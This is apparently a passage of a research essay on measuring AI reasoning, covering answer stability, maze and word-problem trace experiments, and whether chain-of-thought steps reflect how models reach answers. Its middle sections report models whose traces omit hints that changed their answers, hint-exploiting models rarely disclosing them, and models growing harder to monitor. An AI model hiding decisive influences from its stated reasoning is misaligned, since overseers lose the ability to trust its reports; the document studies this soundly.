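An unstable answer may come from a faulty method, a misreading, a slip in calculation or an unlucky choice of token. The evidence is clearest about token choice. The reasoning gap in *UGMathBench* appeared even when the models always chose the most likely token, so random choice did not cause it. The errors in Humanity's First Exam cluster far more than independent slips would. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern in rough estimates, where models made much the same error on every attempt.

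However, a model may repeat an error because it misperceives an image, not because it reasons badly. In Humanity's First Exam, 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The two largest groups were mistakes about position, direction or path (31%) and miscounted objects (23%) (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). More reasoning before the answer helped much less on these questions than on text questions. The 92.4% is therefore a useful measure of reliability but a poor measure of reasoning, especially as 316 of the 544 questions include images.

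The red herrings are a harder case because the problems are text and the reasoning changed. Raju and Netrapalli's account of small inaccuracies in attention could still apply. If an irrelevant passage draws some of a model's attention away from the figures that matter, the same text could cause the same error every time, which would look like a stable misunderstanding. But solving an economics problem includes deciding which facts matter, so a model that uses the wrong ones has reasoned badly in at least one ordinary sense, whatever the mechanism.

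Human answers aren't perfectly stable either, which is a reason not to demand perfect stability from models. On 100 of the problems in *UGMathBench*, students got 56.5% right on their first attempt and 96.1% on their last. Most of them could evidently do the mathematics once they had another try, so the first figure shouldn't be taken as a sign that they couldn't. A fair comparison for the red herrings would give both versions of the questions to economics students. They are used to exam questions in which every sentence matters, so they might fall for some of the red herrings too.

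Researchers could measure how much of the instability comes from rewording by also asking the same version repeatedly as a baseline. Suppose a model solves 62% of problems on all three attempts at the same version, but 56% when it gets three different versions. Changing the version then accounts for 6 percentage points of the failures, and the rest would have occurred anyway. *Humanity's First Exam* allows this comparison because it has repeated attempts at each question as well as four questions per family, but *UGMathBench* does not, because its models would give nearly the same response each time.

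Failing a reworded question shows that a model's method, reading of the question or arithmetic isn't reliable, but a model that passes every version may still be using an unintended rule, like the one Claude used for the stacked shapes.

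## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A language model can reach an answer in one way and write down a different one, and then a score for the written steps doesn't measure the reasoning behind the answer. Step scores have this limit whether a program, a person or a judge model reads the steps, because they rely on the written working to show how the model reached its answer.

A trace is valid if its steps are correct and lead to the answer. It is faithful if its steps are the ones that produced the answer. A model that recalls the answer to the pencil problem, 315, from its training text can still write "12 × 30 = 360, and 360 − 45 = 315", which is valid but unfaithful. Another model might get its answer by adding the 45 pencils instead of subtracting them, and write out that addition. Its trace is faithful but invalid. A reader can check validity from the text alone, but faithfulness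 also depends on what happened inside the model.

### Correct routes after invalid searches

Valid steps and correct answers should at least go together if the steps produce the answers. At Arizona State University, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested this on a task where a program can check the whole trace. They trained small models from scratch to find a route through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search through it, and the route. The searches came from A*, a standard route-finding algorithm:

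1. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, beginning with the start cell.
2. It gives each cell a total: the steps taken to reach it plus the rows and columns still separating it from the goal, ignoring walls. A cell 6 steps from the start, with the goal 3 columns and 4 rows away, gets 6 + 7 = 13.
3. It explores the cell with the lowest total and adds that cell's open neighbours to the list.
4. When it reaches the goal, it reads off the route.

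The trace records every cell the search adds to its list or explores. The checker replays these operations and rejects the trace if, for example, it enters a wall, explores a cell that isn't on the list, or finds a route that differs from the model's answer.

One model was trained on 500,000 mazes made of corridors without loops, and another on 500,000 mazes with randomly placed walls. Each was then tested on new mazes of its own kind. The corridor model found a correct route 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those routes came after a valid trace. The random-wall model found a correct route 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those routes came after a valid trace. The share with valid traces was lower still on harder mazes. In a separate experiment with less training data, 51.8% of correct routes through the hardest mazes came after a valid trace.

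These figures alone are weak evidence that the steps don't matter, because a single error makes a trace invalid. A trace of 3,750 tokens contains about 750 operations. If a model got one operation in 1,500 wrong, about 39% of such traces would contain an error, and many of those errors would concern cells far from the route. Valmeekam and colleagues found that 38% of the traces accompanying correct routes were invalid in mazes with traces of about that length.

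The next experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so each maze kept its own correct route but came with a search of a different maze. The table shows the percentage of correct routes on three of the five types of test maze.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Corridors | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | none | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
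| Corridors | correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Corridors | swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | swapped | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one, yet they did about as well as the others on corridors and much better on caves and random walls. They can't have been working out the route in their traces, because the traces they were trained on had no connection to the mazes they were paired with. The models may have learned from the traces what mazes look like in general, or writing traces may have let them do more computation. Either would raise accuracy even if the steps didn't show how the models found the route.

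When training rewarded only correct routes, the random-wall model's accuracy on its own kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Judged by a step score, its reasoning would have appeared to get worse even as the model became much better at the task. The corridor model's traces stayed about as valid as before.

The main objection is that these models are unlike the ones people use. They have about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were never trained on ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, using corridor mazes and searches written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with the first set, but the most surprising finding did not recur. Swapped traces gave lower accuracy than no traces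 on four of the five types of maze, and on the fifth both scores were below 1%. On one unfamiliar type of corridor maze, training with correct traces gave 99.3% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for swapped traces and 78.2% for none. Every correct route on the corridor mazes followed a valid trace. On caves, though, training without traces worked best, and only a third of the correct routes from the model trained on correct traces followed a valid trace.

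### Influences that the trace leaves out

Nobody can replay a large model's English reasoning as a search, so studies of these models usually look for a known influence on the answer that the trace doesn't mention. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues build a general argument from such cases. They count a trace as faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and the trace leaves out nothing that mattered. This is stricter than the usual meaning of faithfulness, which doesn't require the steps to be sound. They give evidence that real traces fail each requirement.

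In one study, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Models began to favour that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the position. A model may also make a mistake in one step and then use the correct value later without acknowledging the mistake. For example, it might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 and, a few lines later, add the correct value of 13 to the other two sides. The correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written steps.

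Barez and colleagues suggest the cause is that a model processes information along many paths at once, while a trace is a single sequence of text and can describe at most part of the computation. Their best example comes from an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate of the sum with more exact calculation, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits as people learn to do at school. This shows that a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. It is weaker evidence about reasoning traces, because the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer.

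In 2025, Anthropic tested traces written before the answer, in experiments described in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They then counted how often the trace acknowledged the hint in cases where it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that didn't acknowledge the hint were longer on average than those that did, so a long, detailed trace was not evidence of faithfulness. Models rewarded in training for exploiting the hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

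Later results vary widely. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and found that they acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency least often, at 35.5%. Part of the variation comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points, and for hints based on a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Reasoning models seem to disclose hints more often than other models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length.

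The hint experiments show that a trace can omit the influence that decided the answer, and that checking its steps would not reveal the omission. They don't show that the steps generally have no effect on the answer, because a hint gives the model the answer and so leaves it less need to work it out. Most benchmark questions contain no hints.

### Problems too hard to solve without working

The written steps are likely to matter on hard problems because a model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence before it writes the next token. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

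*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this, though its main conclusion is sceptical. The team, which includes some of the maze researchers, trained small models on computer-generated word problems in which some quantities, such as the number of organs in a salt marsh full of manatees, depend on others. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. The table gives accuracy in percent; a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

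| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Models trained on swapped traces or no traces still solved most short problems, evidently without useful written steps. On problems with 20 operations, both scored about the same as always answering zero, while models trained on correct traces scored 83.3%. Swapped traces were never better than no traces, unlike in the mazes. The content of the trace clearly mattered once the problems were long enough.

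The trace didn't have to be readable, however. With the first 30% of each trace's sentences scrambled, the model still did far better than one with no trace. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled only the first 10%, accuracy was as good as with correct traces, although the checker rejected every trace the model wrote. That rejection is weak evidence about the rest of the trace, which was still well formed. These results fit an interpretation proposed in *State over Tokens* (2025), that the tokens store the state of a computation from one step to the next, whatever they mean to an English reader. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes an extreme case in which models solved some problems with strings of dots in place of a readable trace. Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but they can't pass a result from one step to the next as a written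 number can.

Even the models trained only on correct traces gave some correct answers with invalid steps, and the share of correct answers with such steps rose from 0.5% at 15 operations to 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, nearly half of the invalid traces didn't follow the format closely enough for the program to read them. In the rest, the arithmetic was almost always right, but a step usually used the wrong quantity, sometimes one that had the same value as the right one. Such errors affected about 16% of correct answers at 23 operations, and a reader who checked only the arithmetic would have missed them.

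If a model can solve a problem without writing out steps, the steps it does write may be an explanation added for the reader. The range of problems models can solve this way is growing. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests in which GPT-6 Astra, without written steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), links this ability to better pretraining and to some changes in model design, so it is likely to keep growing.

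Step scores are least informative about strong models on easy benchmarks, where they are also easiest to collect. A simple control is to run each model on the same questions without letting it write out steps. If accuracy stays the same, the step score describes the quality of the explanation, and there is no reason to assume that it also describes how the model got the answer.

### When the process matters

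Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the July 2026 Quanta essay, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who helped create ConceptARC, accepts that reasoning models are more accurate but says that their traces aren't necessarily faithful and that much of the text can be removed. Mitchell thinks that whether this is a problem depends on how the model is used. Biologists, for example, rely on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, without knowing which statistical associations it uses. But Mitchell also says "You want the right answer for the right reason", because that lets people trust a system when they can't check its answers.

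Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, compares traces to a person mumbling to jog their memory. On this account, the model does something between pattern matching and reasoning, and the tokens make it more likely to retrieve a suitable answer. In the group's position paper, *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) limit the claim to what traces mean to a reader. They accept that traces help the model and don't object to research into how.

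Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He says that a model that solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026 "is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone can read its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces from their reasoning models. Outsiders who score these models' steps are therefore usually grading text prepared for a reader. Bubeck also dismisses Apple's puzzle results as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. That may be right, but it concerns whether the models get the answers, not whether their traces are faithful.

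Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, doubts that the usual training encourages faithful traces. That training typically rewards correct answers, so a trace that reaches the correct answer gets the same reward whether or not it is faithful.

Mitchell's position seems the most reasonable. A mathematician with a proof that Lean accepts doesn't need the model's trace to be valid or faithful. A doctor can check a model's explanation of a diagnosis against medical knowledge, and a valid explanation helps with that even if the model copied the diagnosis from a similar case. Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know whether the model would be right about the next patient, when the familiar case no longer applies. It matters for the same reason to anyone who claims to measure reasoning ability, since that claim is also about how the model would do on new problems.

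### What would validate a step score

One test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. In the pencil problem, a researcher could replace "12 × 30 = 360" with "12 × 30 = 370" and let the model continue. An answer of 325 would show that the model used the line. An answer of 315 would be ambiguous, because the model might have ignored the line or noticed the mistake. Barez and colleagues point out that the edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, which can affect the answer for unrelated reasons. They add that a model may have several ways to reach the same result. If someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144, the model still answers 12, though it might have used that line if it had been there.

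Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing steps can also test the step scores themselves. Removing a step that ReasonEval rates as redundant should leave the answer unchanged, and removing one it rates as necessary should change the answer more often. If the answer changed equally often in both cases, the score would be measuring how the solution reads, not which steps produced the answer.

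Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of their word problems but asked for a different quantity that needed only some of the original steps. Earlier work had treated the models' short solutions as evidence of planning. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps had been needed for the original question. The researchers conclude that the apparent planning came partly from how the questions were posed. But more than 96% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps, so the models did mostly adjust to the new question.

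A second kind of validation compares the trace with measurements inside the model. After a model has written 360, researchers can record its internal numbers, replace some of them with those from a run where the total was 370, and see whether the answer becomes 325. This avoids the odd text of an edited trace, though the replacement can also change more than the researchers intended. It tests whether an internal representation affects the answer, which is stronger evidence than finding that a stated rule fits the output, as in the grid puzzles, or that similar tasks have similar representations. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so most outside researchers can't use it on the leading commercial models.

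The third test is prediction. If a step score measures an ability that accuracy misses, then among models with similar accuracy, those with better steps should do better on new and harder problems. The Filtered Reasoning Score did not pass, since it predicted accuracy on other benchmarks no better than accuracy itself did. The experiments with checkable traces give mixed results for validity:

| Models compared | Similar accuracy on | Model with valid traces, new task (%) | Model without valid traces, new task (%) |
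|---|---|---|---|
| Small corridor models, correct and swapped traces | familiar corridors | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct and swapped traces | familiar corridors | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Word problems, correct and 10% scrambled traces | up to 15 operations | 83.3 | 83.9 |

The new task is caves in the first two rows and problems with 20 operations in the third. Valid traces were associated with better performance on the new task only for Qwen3-8B, the one pretrained model of the three. That result may be the most relevant to the models people use, but it comes from a single model and a single kind of puzzle. A score could also predict performance without the traces being faithful, for instance if better models write better explanations, so the prediction test has to be combined with at least one test that intervenes on the steps or on the model.
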